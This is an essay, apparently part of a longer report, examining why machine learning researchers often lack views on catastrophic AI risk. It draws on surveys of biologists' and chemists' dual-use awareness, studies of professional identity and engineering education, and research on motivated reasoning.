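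In the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, 16% of respondents who were doing or managing research at the time thought their work had dual-use potential. The true share among American biologists may be lower, because people may have been keener to take part if their work involved "select agents", which are dangerous microbes and toxins that the US government regulates closely. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents at some point, but the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally be working with them. Some of those respondents had probably done so before the rules came in, or misunderstood the question.

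The survey also listed seven categories of experiment that a government advisory board thought might need special review. Eighty-two respondents said their current work fell into at least one of them, but about 25 of these respondents (30%) did not consider their work dual-use. They may have failed to recognise an obvious danger, or they may have judged sensibly, because the board intended the categories as a first filter and did not assume that everything they caught was dangerous. The description of the categories was also long and technical, so some respondents may not have read it.

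About 15% of respondents (260 of 1,744) had changed their research or how they communicated it because they feared someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. The most common change was limiting conversations about their work (9%). Some had decided against working with particular people (4%) or dropped a specific project or experiment (4%), and only 1% had decided against submitting a paper to a journal.

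People who considered their work dual-use were much more likely to have changed their research for fear of misuse, at 38% compared with 11% of the rest. But the second group was over five times larger, so it included more of the people who had made changes, about 127 compared with 81. It seems odd to change one's research for fear of misuse but not consider it dual-use. One explanation is that the survey asked about current work but past changes. Forty-nine people had left a research area altogether, and some of them may no longer have been doing work that could be misused.

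Specialists expected far fewer scientists to have changed their work than the survey found. In March 2008, 59 people at an international biosecurity forum in Budapest guessed how many American life scientists had taken steps such as dropping research or altering collaborations, and 43 of them (73%) guessed fewer than ten. The survey alone had found 72 people who had decided against a collaboration. Some respondents may have exaggerated, but the guess could be right only if most of those 72 were wrong about their own conduct.

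It is understandable that the specialists underestimated their colleagues, because concerns that people don't discuss are hard to notice. The journals of the American Society for Microbiology had checked more than 16,000 papers for dual-use concerns, and only four had been modified as a result. In the survey, 38 people said they had modified a paper because of such concerns, and many probably did so before an editor saw it. AI safety researchers could make the same mistake if they judge their colleagues by public statements and published work.

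### Familiar problems with the numbers

The biologists' estimates had some of the same oddities as AI researchers' estimates. When asked for the chance that dual-use research would help someone commit bioterrorism within five years, they gave a mean answer of 28% but a median of 10%. The most common answers, in order, were 5%, 10% and 50%. For an attack of any kind somewhere in the world, the most common answer was the ambiguous 50%. In 29 cases, respondents gave an attack in the United States a higher chance than an attack anywhere in the world, which is impossible.

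The average estimate was also almost the same across kinds of research. People who considered their work dual-use gave an average within three percentage points of the overall figure, although they were over three times as likely to have changed something. A survey of probability estimates alone would not have shown that difference.

Many scientists supported safeguards without knowing whether they existed. In the American survey, 82% thought scientific societies should have codes of conduct for dual-use research, but 66% didn't know whether they belonged to a society that had one. Of those who said they belonged to one, 85 named AAAS, which had no code of conduct for its members. Over two-thirds didn't know whether journals in their field checked papers for dual-use potential. Many of these people had presumably never needed to know, but people can easily support a code in principle without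 having thought about what it should forbid.

The British seminars and the American survey conflict less than they appear to. Even in the survey, 85% of respondents had changed nothing. They also read a definition of dual-use research before deciding whether theirs qualified, so the survey can't show how many would have raised the subject themselves. The anthrax letters may also have made the danger more vivid to American scientists.

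### Has awareness improved since then?

*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes research outside Britain, in countries including Argentina, Australia, Israel, Kenya and Ukraine, that also found practising life scientists had little awareness of dual-use threats or the Biological Weapons Convention. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that in a Swiss project, awareness was greatest among scientists who handled harmful infectious agents and some who worked in synthetic biology, which redesigns living things for new purposes. These scientists regularly discussed security in their laboratories. Participants thought awareness was low elsewhere, even among biosafety officers and managers.

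Graduate students in the Swiss project said their university courses had not discussed misuse, even when they covered biosafety and scientific integrity. In 2018, an international survey linked to iGEM, a synthetic biology competition for student teams, received 192 responses from 74 universities in 29 countries. Its organisers concluded from the survey and a workshop that universities had so far failed to build dual-use issues into their teaching.

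A more recent survey, *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025), compared what biologists did with what they thought they should do. It analysed answers from 127 people at a leading American university who worked in laboratories that directly manipulate DNA or RNA. The survey, conducted in early 2022, randomly assigned each person questions about one subject, such as laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse or the release of dangerous information. About 70% of those asked about accidents had received training on them, compared with 13% for deliberate misuse and 7% for information release. Each group had only 33 to 37 people, so the 13% represents about five, but the gap between accidents and misuse is too large to be an effect of small numbers.

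Greene and colleagues found that most respondents considered risks in their own laboratory less often than they thought a typical scientist in the field should. Only two of 31 people met their own standard for deliberate misuse, and seven of 25 did for accidents. Students, postdoctoral researchers and other staff most often said that they never or almost never considered misuse. Yet 82% of those asked about misuse agreed at least slightly that considering it was their responsibility, even if only unofficially.

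That combination helps us understand AI researchers, most of whom agreed in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey that creators of AI should answer for its effects. People can evidently accept a responsibility without thinking about it very often. But the biologists may also have had little potential harm to think about. Of 91 people, 71 said their laboratory could do no harm or only a small amount, even if they were careless. Greene and colleagues suspect that some of them underestimated the danger because nobody had taught them to look for it.

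The small number of known cases could make limited attention to misuse seem reasonable, but a case becomes known only if somebody recognises the problem. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research after 2001, but that few worrying experiments came to light and people kept citing the same handful. In the 2007 survey, only 1% of respondents had ever contacted an editor because a paper they were reviewing seemed to threaten national security. This could be because dangerous papers were rare or because reviewers weren't looking for them.

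Dando still thought awareness was low almost twenty years after the seminars. Millett, Dando and Shang (2024), in *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*, wrote that people involved in the scientific revolution "often do not grasp the dangers of hostile misuse". They were arguing for more education, so they had a reason to stress the problem. Researchers have not asked comparable groups of biologists the same questions over those two decades, so it is hard to say whether awareness has risen.

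### What do chemists know?

The history of chemical weapons gives chemists more reason than most scientists to think about misuse. They also have a strong treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it. By late 2014 the treaty had 190 member states, and its members had destroyed more than 85% of their declared stockpiles, according to the OPCW's *Education and Engagement* (2014).

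Studies that measure how much chemists know about the treaty are hard to find, so the main evidence is expert judgement. In 2007, participants at an international workshop in Zagreb concluded that awareness of the treaty among scientists and engineers "remains poor" in all countries. They gave no percentage, and they wanted governments to do more to inform scientists. Their conclusion is plausible because they knew the profession well, but it doesn't show whether chemists knew more or less than the biologists in the seminars.

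The OPCW's scientific advisers recommended a working group on education in 2004, but it didn't meet until 2012. Meanwhile, the OPCW worked with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which represents chemists worldwide. IUPAC's *Education, outreach, and codes of conduct to further the norms and obligations* describes a joint workshop in Oxford in 2005 with 27 participants from 18 countries. These efforts suggest that specialists thought chemists knew too little, but a workshop of 27 people is almost no evidence about the rest of the profession.

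Organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that used AI to design medicines, to speak about how someone might misuse its technology. "The thought had never previously struck us," Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi et al. (2022) wrote in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, in a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They had spent decades using computers to improve human health. They also wrote that their training had not covered misuse and that machine learning research didn't require anyone to consider it.

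One company's experience shows that people can work for decades with technology that someone could turn to harm, in a field with a notorious history, and never make the connection, though it can't tell us how common this is. The people at this company considered the question only after an invitation from outside. Once they had, they were worried enough to publish a warning to others in their field. Before the invitation, an observer could easily have assumed that they had considered the danger and dismissed it.

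### Do AI researchers give the same replies?

AI researchers were probably at least as familiar with the debate about their field as British biologists were with theirs. Most of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI safety, while it was unusual for even 10% of a seminar audience to have heard of the mousepox experiment. The comparison favours AI researchers, because the name of a subject is easier to recognise than a single experiment, and all the biologists would surely have heard of bioterrorism. Still, these figures give little sign that AI researchers are unusually ignorant.

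Several replies recur across the two fields.

| Reply | Biologists in the seminars | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| It will happen anyway | Somebody else would do the experiment | About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought AGI inevitable |
| The danger lies elsewhere | Terrorists would use simpler methods | Some of Gates's interviewees thought misuse or other large-scale risks were worse |
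| Others are dealing with it | Governments monitor publications and develop defences | Society, governments or the leading companies have it under control |
| It isn't up to me | A scientist is a small cog in a large system | Other people have more suitable skills or priorities |
| Controls hurt only the honest | Dangerous people would evade review | Gates didn't ask about controls |

The similarities are loose. An AI researcher who thinks AGI is inevitable may want more safety research for that reason, whereas the biologists used inevitability to argue against restrictions. The bottom row is probably missing an entry because the questions differed. Gates asked whether arguments about AI were valid, and Dando and Rappert asked whether someone should have stopped an experiment. If they had swapped questions, AI researchers might well have complained about regulation, and biologists might have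 had to explain what they thought about the threat.

The closest match is the belief that others are dealing with the problem. Seminar participants often assumed that governments were reading scientific papers for signs of danger and preparing countermeasures. If researchers think officials are watching, and officials rely on researchers to report anything worrying, nobody may be watching. Either group can check by asking the other, which takes much less work than forming a view on the whole subject.

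In both fields, awareness also seems to depend on what people work on. Swiss scientists who handled dangerous microbes regularly discussed misuse, and the people from leading AI companies whom Field and colleagues interviewed regularly discussed AI that automates AI research. Most members of a large profession work on something else. The similarity between the fields makes it less likely that low awareness comes from something peculiar to AI researchers, such as unusual optimism about technology. It also weakens the idea that they lack a view only because catastrophic AI risk is speculative, since biologists knew little about misuse even though it had already produced weapons.

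### Where the comparison breaks down

Biologists were mostly discussing hostile users. A well-meaning virologist can reasonably say that the danger comes from somebody else and that rules for honest scientists won't stop a terrorist. An AI researcher can say the same about misuse, but not about loss of control, because there the danger comes from systems that honest developers build, and rules would bind those developers.

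Loss of control is more like a laboratory accident than like misuse, because neither requires anyone to intend harm. In Greene and colleagues' survey, biologists were much more likely to have had training on accidents than on misuse. They pay more attention to accidents, which have injured colleagues and for which employers have procedures, so the seminars are not good evidence that biologists ignore every danger in their work. AI researchers have no comparable record of systems escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, and many have never worked with a system that plausibly could.

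AI researchers may also find it harder than biologists to tell whether misuse is a concern for their own work. A biologist usually knows whether their laboratory handles dangerous microbes, though some dual-use work involves none. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train neural networks may have no idea whether someone will use it to sort photographs or to build a much more capable agent. This uncertainty makes the danger easier to overlook, but it also means that a smaller share of AI researchers than of biologists can safely assume the question is irrelevant to them.

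Biology also differs from AI in having a history of weapons, which makes the biologists' low awareness more surprising. They had real programmes and attacks to learn from, but the seminar participants very rarely mentioned the state programmes of the twentieth century. A shocking event may hold people's attention for a while without the next generation learning about it. Clear examples may persuade the AI researchers who are waiting for them, but biology's experience gives little reason to expect that examples alone will inform the whole field.

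Treaties haven't made scientists aware of misuse either. AI has no equivalent of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which oblige governments to prohibit these weapons and so give governments a reason to inform scientists. In 1996, members of the Biological Weapons Convention stressed the importance of covering the convention in textbooks and in scientific and medical education. Nine years later, Dando and Rappert met several hundred life scientists, most of whom knew nothing about it, and concluded that any UK efforts to inform them had not been very effective.

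## What part does professional identity play?

Professional identity is a person's sense of what their occupation is, what it is good at and what it is responsible for. It could leave a machine learning researcher with no view on catastrophic risk, even if she knows the arguments and has time to think about them, because the question seems like someone else's job. When biologists called themselves small cogs, they were describing their job as well as their influence. Sociologists have described how people in a field can treat a question as outside their competence, how students can learn in training that it isn't technical work, and how people can use the division of labour to leave it to the next person.

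### Outside our competence

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for the ways scientists describe science to separate it from something else. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who competed with the Church for authority and with engineers for support. Tyndall presented science as practical and useful when he argued against the Church, but as pure knowledge, worth having whether or not anyone used it, when he argued against the engineers. Both descriptions were partly true, and he chose whichever suited the argument.

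Boundary work can also protect scientists from blame. In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was benefiting from American research and considered restricting what universities could share. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied in 1982 that open university science contributed little to the problem, which came mostly from transfers of technology. The panel may well have been right, but as Gieryn pointed out, separating science from technology this way also freed scientists from responsibility for what others did with their results.

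AI researchers might begin to treat social effects as outside their job when critics ask them to answer for what the technology could do. They reply that they study algorithms, and that social effects are a matter for economists, philosophers or regulators. Students hear this from their supervisors and take it as a plain description of the subject. Having no opinion about a catastrophe then looks professional, so nobody needs to argue that one is unlikely.

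*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) lists several claims of this kind that circulate in the field, including that long-term effects are too difficult to predict and that social effects are outside researchers' expertise. It adds that hardly anyone argues explicitly in print that machine learning is neutral, so the boundary is mostly unwritten and hard to measure.

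Saying "that isn't my field" can also be honest modesty. Researchers don't learn how governments behave in an arms race by training neural networks. One way to test for modesty is to see whether researchers are equally modest about AI's benefits. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked how AI's benefits compare with its risks, 87% said the benefits outweighed or matched the risks, 9% said the risks were greater, and only about 4% gave neither answer. Most respondents were therefore willing to judge AI's effects on society as a whole, a subject at least as far from computer science as whether people could lose control of an AI system. But they were answering a survey question, and some might have declined to give a verdict in conversation.

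### What students learn to leave out

The best-known evidence about training comes from engineering. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), by the sociologist Erin Cech, found that students' concern for public welfare fell significantly over the course of their degrees. Cech followed students at four American colleges: a large state school, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and a college that taught only engineering. More than 300 students took part, according to *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), an article from NSPE, a society of professional engineers.

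An earlier paper, *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same group of students. It covers 245 people who started engineering degrees in 2003 and stayed in the subject. They answered online surveys every year for four years. The table compares their average first-year ratings with their third-year ratings, or with their fourth-year ratings in the bottom row.

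| What students rated for importance | First year | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities (out of 5) | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology (out of 5) | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines (out of 5) | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Improving society and helping others (out of 4) | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

The top three rows are about what makes a successful career, and the bottom row is about what students found personally important. Students' interest in how people use machines fell six times as far as their rating of ethical responsibility, which stayed high. Students can keep believing that engineers have duties to the public while losing interest in the knowledge needed to carry them out.

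Cech attributes the decline to the degree programmes. In their first year, students rated their programme's emphasis on mathematics and science at 3.73 out of 4, compared with 2.81 for ethical and social issues. Those who saw more emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities kept more of their concern. But the statistical models explained only about 4% to 6% of the variation in how much students changed. Students who already cared about society may also have noticed more ethics in the same lectures. The study had no comparison group from other subjects, so it is hard to know how much of the decline would occur among students of that age whatever they studied.

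According to the University of North Carolina at Charlotte's summary of the 2014 article *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, the colleges differed in how strongly they emphasised public welfare, but their students' beliefs differed little. This complicates Cech's explanation. The summary also reports that interest in public welfare did not return after college among those who took engineering jobs, which counts against the idea that students were simply too busy with exams to care.

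Cech suspects that separate ethics courses may even contribute to the problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, she describes them as "bracketed off" from what some people see as the real, technical content. A student could pass such a course and learn mainly that ethics is separate from technical work.

None of these students were machine learning researchers, many of whom trained in mathematics, physics or computer science. The figures are also about two decades old. Cech's work makes it plausible that technical training narrows what people think about, but it can't show how much of the silence on catastrophic AI risk comes from training.

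### Somebody else's part of the system

Software engineers build large programs out of modules, which are self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) argue that this habit also shapes how developers think about responsibility. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone outside their team should deal with it.

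Participants' views on who was responsible for preventing harm depended on where their work fell between research and use. An academic who had developed a general way to improve machine learning models thought that any possible misuse applied equally to the whole field. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation thought that the client who eventually used the system was responsible for bias. A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality services to the defence industry worked close to the users, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with them.

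Each of these people had a reasonable case. The academic couldn't foresee every use of a general method, and the translation engineer didn't choose the clients. But if everyone in the chain reasons this way, the question can go unanswered. One participant said he didn't think about responsible AI because nobody had given him time for it in his working week.

The same reasoning could easily apply to catastrophic risk, though the interviews weren't about it. Loss of control depends on what a system can do, what it tends to do and where people deploy it, and a different team may work on each. Each team can truthfully say that its own part is harmless without the others. Whether the whole is dangerous then depends on how the parts combine, and no team has the job of assessing that.

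*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports similar results from interviews with developers, who mostly left the final responsibility to users even when they were committed to preventing harm. They thought of harm mainly as physical. One developer of healthcare AI was less detached and felt directly responsible for some users' well-being, but a patient is much easier to picture than the people a future catastrophe would harm.

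Widder and Nafus also found that developers could step outside the role. One woman's team had a potential client who wanted to track garment workers on video. She watched the footage, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them for taking breaks. Her team kept the project at low priority until the client went away. Other participants became uncomfortable when friends or relatives asked what their work was for. So these developers could still think about harm, but their jobs gave them few occasions to do it.

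### What earns citations

Researchers also learn their profession's values from its most admired papers. Birhane and colleagues studied the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They recorded the values expressed in each of more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no need in society that the work might meet. Only one discussed possible harms, and one other mentioned them in passing.

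What authors leave out of a paper is weak evidence of what they believe. Conference papers are short, and a paper about a faster optimisation method may have no harm to discuss. Some of these papers date from a time when machine learning could do far less, and all of them were written before NeurIPS began requesting broader impact statements in 2020. The papers are better evidence of what the field rewards, because authors write for reviewers, and the papers show what successful authors thought reviewers wanted. A university researcher told Widder and Nafus about presenting at conferences, "Usually they just want to see your result."

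A later study extended the idea to many more papers, using a different method. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. Performance, generalisability and novelty again stood out in AI subfields such as computer vision, even though the ten values also included implications for society and a category for fairness, privacy and ethics. The agreement is reassuring, but abstracts leave out most of a paper, and Birhane and colleagues had warned that automated searches favour values that are easy to spot.

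A doctoral student who wants a career in this field has good reason to spend an extra week improving a result rather than deciding what she thinks about extinction, which would give her nothing to publish. The pressure is weaker if she can turn her concern into an experiment. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) drew on 75 interviews and found that some work on AI ethics had gained legitimacy among technologists by relying on automation and numbers. This finding and the preference for technical introductions in Gates and Burns's pilot suggest that researchers will accept a subject as theirs when it looks like the rest of their work.

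### How human-level machines became an embarrassing subject

The founders of AI talked openly about human-level machines. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of those founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The field lost funding when it failed to deliver on such promises. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had fallen far short of its aims, and support for it in British universities shrank. Companies invested heavily in a new generation of AI programs in the 1980s, but many of these disappointed their buyers, and funding fell again. Researchers call these periods of reduced funding "AI winters".

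Many who stayed in the field chose narrower problems with measurable results and gave their work plainer names, such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". The *New York Times* journalist John Markoff reported in 2005 that at the field's low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". In the early 2000s, a small group of researchers revived the ambition that others had learned to disown and began promoting the term "artificial general intelligence".

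The stigma began as a reaction to optimism, but it made fear look foolish too. Researchers can't easily ask what happens if human-level machines escape control when serious colleagues don't talk about such machines. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The field's winters are a reason to distrust predictions of when human-level machines will arrive, but they provide no information about what the machines would do, so the field drew a somewhat broader lesson than the evidence supports.

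People who took the danger seriously built their own institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes them as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas came largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from the study of existential risk. The paper examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and argues that these four activities sustain one another. A student might read about the danger on a forum, get career advice from the same community, and then do research that people on the forum discuss. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes the paper as finding that close networks and shared jargon help give the community its influence,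 but that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and may lack intellectual variety.

Academic machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers gave each other reasons to stay away. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that most academics used to regard alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work internally, compares their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said that they didn't know how to write such papers. Transformer's main funder is also a major funder of AI safety, so the article's criticism of that community is unlikely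 to come from hostility.

This separation makes it easy for mainstream researchers to avoid having a view. If catastrophic risk is the speciality of a group with its own forums, funders and vocabulary, a computer vision researcher can treat it as something that group believes. Even researchers who study AI's harms have divided into camps. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. They didn't measure how separate either camp is from the rest of machine learning.

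The stigma has weakened a great deal. About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought AGI inevitable, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, which trains new safety researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years. So embarrassment better explains why researchers had no view in 2010 than why they might have none now. Some of that embarrassment may survive as impatience with hype. Among researchers who didn't think AGI inevitable, 10% named hype as their greatest worry and 1% named existential risk or alignment. Among those who did, the figures were 2% and 5%. But someone who has thought hard about AGI and expects it never to arrive would also worry more about hype than about extinction, so we can't tell from these figures whether the researchers' answers were a reflex or a considered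 view.

### Weapons scientists who had an answer

Professional identity does not always keep people from thinking about danger and forming a view of it, even when they design nuclear weapons. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear campaigner, studied scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California in the late 1980s. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he reports that they thought their work was ethical because nuclear weapons deterred war. Some thought it more ethical than designing conventional weapons, since armies actually use those.

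The scientists' politics varied, and some were liberals who disliked much of their government's policy. Gusterson argues that they learned their confidence through life at the laboratory. Many had come for the interesting physics and the excellent equipment. They went through a long security investigation, learned to keep secrets from their families, and worked for months or years towards a nuclear test. A successful test showed that they could predict and control the weapon, and made it easier to believe that people could control nuclear weapons in general. He thought that anti-nuclear activists similarly learned their fear from other activists.

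This was a firm view by the standards used for AI researchers. The scientists had met the question many times, including from protesters at the gates. They could give a reason for their view, and they acted on it. Their reasons were much the same, which suggests that most of them had picked the reason up at work, but a view learned from an employer can still be firm.

Gusterson studied one laboratory near the end of the Cold War, and ethnography can't establish how common each belief was. Still, his account shows that a technical profession doesn't necessarily make its members silent about danger. It seems more likely that people learn an answer from their profession when outsiders keep asking them for one. Nobody at Livermore could claim to do only physics and have no idea what it was for, but a researcher who improves a method for training neural networks can say something very similar,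 and nobody at the next conference will press her on it.

If this is right, AI researchers with firm views should be most common at employers whose stated goal raises the question of catastrophic risk. The difference that Field and colleagues found between company staff and academics fits this. Some companies also offer their staff an answer. Transformer describes company leaders who warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic and then argue that they must build it before less careful people do. Like deterrence, this argument treats the danger as a reason to do the work. An employee may learn to defend it well without ever comparing it with the alternatives. Believers also seek out these employers, so some staff may have held their views before they joined.

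### From accepting responsibility to studying the risk

O'Donovan and colleagues found that two-thirds of researchers wanted the creators of AI to be responsible for its effects in the world. The result surprised the team, because developers of earlier technologies had often passed responsibility to users. It is the strongest evidence against this line of explanation, since it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the profession treats consequences as outside its responsibility.

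The wording leaves some room for doubt, because the statement was about "the people who create AI systems" and most of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The academic who told Widder and Nafus about his general-purpose method could have agreed with the statement while thinking of the companies that use such methods. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for how it is used. Nearly a quarter of the worries that researchers wrote down were about how people use AI, such as malicious use or overuse. But many respondents also worried about matters such as training data and the power of AI companies, so they clearly didn't attribute every problem to how the technology is used.

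Research topics offer a rough check on whether acceptance leads to action. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442, or about 6%, that concerned AI safety or ethics. About 3% of all the papers dealt with safety, including those that also dealt with ethics. Safety here includes problems such as unreliable performance on unfamiliar data. Three of the twelve conferences specialise in safety or ethics, so the share at ordinary machine learning conferences was probably lower, though the filter will have missed some relevant papers.

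The gap between two-thirds accepting responsibility and 6% of papers is wide, but part of it is reasonable. Most car engineers accept responsibility for safety without publishing on crashes. A researcher can act on her responsibility by testing a model more carefully, refusing a project or teaching students about risks, and none of that would appear in a count of papers. Nobody has followed the same researchers to see whether those who accept responsibility later change what they work on. The engineering students give some reason to doubt that they do, since they continued to endorse ethical responsibility in principle while losing interest in how technology affects people.

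Widder and Nafus's interviews suggest that having something definite to do might make the difference. One participant's team had built tools for detecting faces and removed the parts that would have made it easy to recognise whose face it was. He knew that other people could still train such a system themselves, but he had found a change within his own module that made harm a little harder. A general duty to prevent catastrophe doesn't give a researcher such a definite task. In their calls, Arkose's staff tried to provide one by suggesting research close to each person's existing work. Many researchers who accept responsibility may never have asked what part of the problem could be theirs, and these suggestions gave participants an answer.

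## What part does motivated reasoning play?

A machine learning researcher who concluded that her work could contribute to a catastrophe might have to change her research, turn down a well-paid job or think less of her past work. She has reason to hope that the danger is small, and that hope might affect how she weighs the evidence. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People on both sides of the AI debate accuse each other of it, but it is hard to demonstrate, and there is little evidence about AI researchers in particular.

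### Wishing, avoiding and excusing

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a reasoning task. This includes the wish to be right, which usually makes people think more carefully, but the wish to reach a particular conclusion can bias their reasoning. Kunda argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they want a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. So they search their memory for facts that support the conclusion they want, and don't notice that they would have recalled other facts if they had wanted a different one. A researcher who hopes AI is safe might remember chatbots' silly mistakes and forget the times their abilities surprised her. She would believe she had weighed the evidence, though strong enough arguments could still make her accept an unwelcome conclusion.

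Motivated reasoning can help explain why a researcher has no view, as well as why she has a mistaken one. If she wants to carry on with her work, she doesn't need to believe that the risk is zero. She can decide that nobody knows and stop thinking about it. She may also have no view because she isn't motivated to get this particular question right. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. Few machine learning researchers expect to have to justify their views on extinction to anyone.

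People can also avoid the evidence. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, call avoidance "active" only if a person knows the information exists and would avoid it even if it were free. In one experiment they describe, people could learn whether they had either of two incurable herpes viruses. For one virus, 5% gave up $10 to avoid the result, and 16% did so for the other, which most participants thought more serious. A researcher who skips a long report on AI risk only because she is busy isn't actively avoiding it by this definition. Nor were the researchers who ignored Gates's invitation actively avoiding information about AI safety, since the invitation didn't mention it.

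Golman and colleagues count biased interpretation as a form of information avoidance, so their term overlaps with Kunda's "motivated reasoning". It is clearer to use "information avoidance" for not looking at evidence and "motivated reasoning" for what people do with evidence they have seen.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people exempt their own conduct from their moral standards. They may tell themselves that others do worse, or that the responsibility belongs to their employer. People can do this without misjudging the risk. An engineer could put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and feel untroubled because the company decides what to build. The developers Widder and Nafus interviewed often passed responsibility to others in this way, although some were describing real limits on their power.

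### Why disagreement doesn't prove bias

Suppose two researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 20%. Both then read about an experimental result that is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise (a likelihood ratio of 3). To update her estimate, each researcher converts it to odds, multiplies by 3 and converts back. Odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, or about 2.9%, and odds of 20 to 80 become 60 to 80, or about 42.9%. The gap between their estimates grows from 19 percentage points to about 40, though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

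A person's reasoning is biased when the likelihood ratio they assign to evidence depends on what they want to be true. In the table, the third researcher wants the risk to be small, so she treats the result as half as informative as it is.

| Researcher | Estimate before | Likelihood ratio used | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, initially sceptical | 1% | 3 | 2.9% |
| Unbiased, initially worried | 20% | 3 | 42.9% |
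| Biased, initially worried | 20% | 1.5 | 27.3% |
| Unbiased, initially less worried | 11.1% | 3 | 27.3% |

The bottom two researchers end up with the same estimate, so the estimate alone can't show which of them was biased. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) makes a similar point about beliefs in general, which combine what people thought before with how informative they find the news. Most surveys of AI researchers record only the estimate in the final column.

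People can rate unwelcome evidence as weak without engaging in motivated reasoning. Golman and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Participants thought less of whichever study contradicted them. Wishful thinking could explain this result, but people with good grounds for a belief should also be somewhat suspicious of a study that conflicts with it. For example, a physicist would doubt a report of a working perpetual motion machine even if she wanted it to be true.

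Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two of the standard experiments on political bias change other things besides what people want to be true. In one, participants read about identical research methods but are told either a politically welcome result or an unwelcome one. The unwelcome result often also contradicts what they already believe. In the other, the same information comes with the endorsement of a friendly or a hostile source, and a source they distrust may really be less reliable.

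Psychologists raised much the same objection in the 1970s, according to Kunda, who hoped to answer it by studying how motives affect memory and reasoning. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier research doesn't justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable. It may still be common, but a critic needs more than a researcher's dismissive reaction to show bias. The passages in Field's survey barely changed anyone's mind. Readers may have been resisting an unwelcome conclusion, or they may equally have judged that a few pages of argument contained little evidence, in which case a likelihood ratio close to 1 would have been correct.

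### What stakes do to judgement

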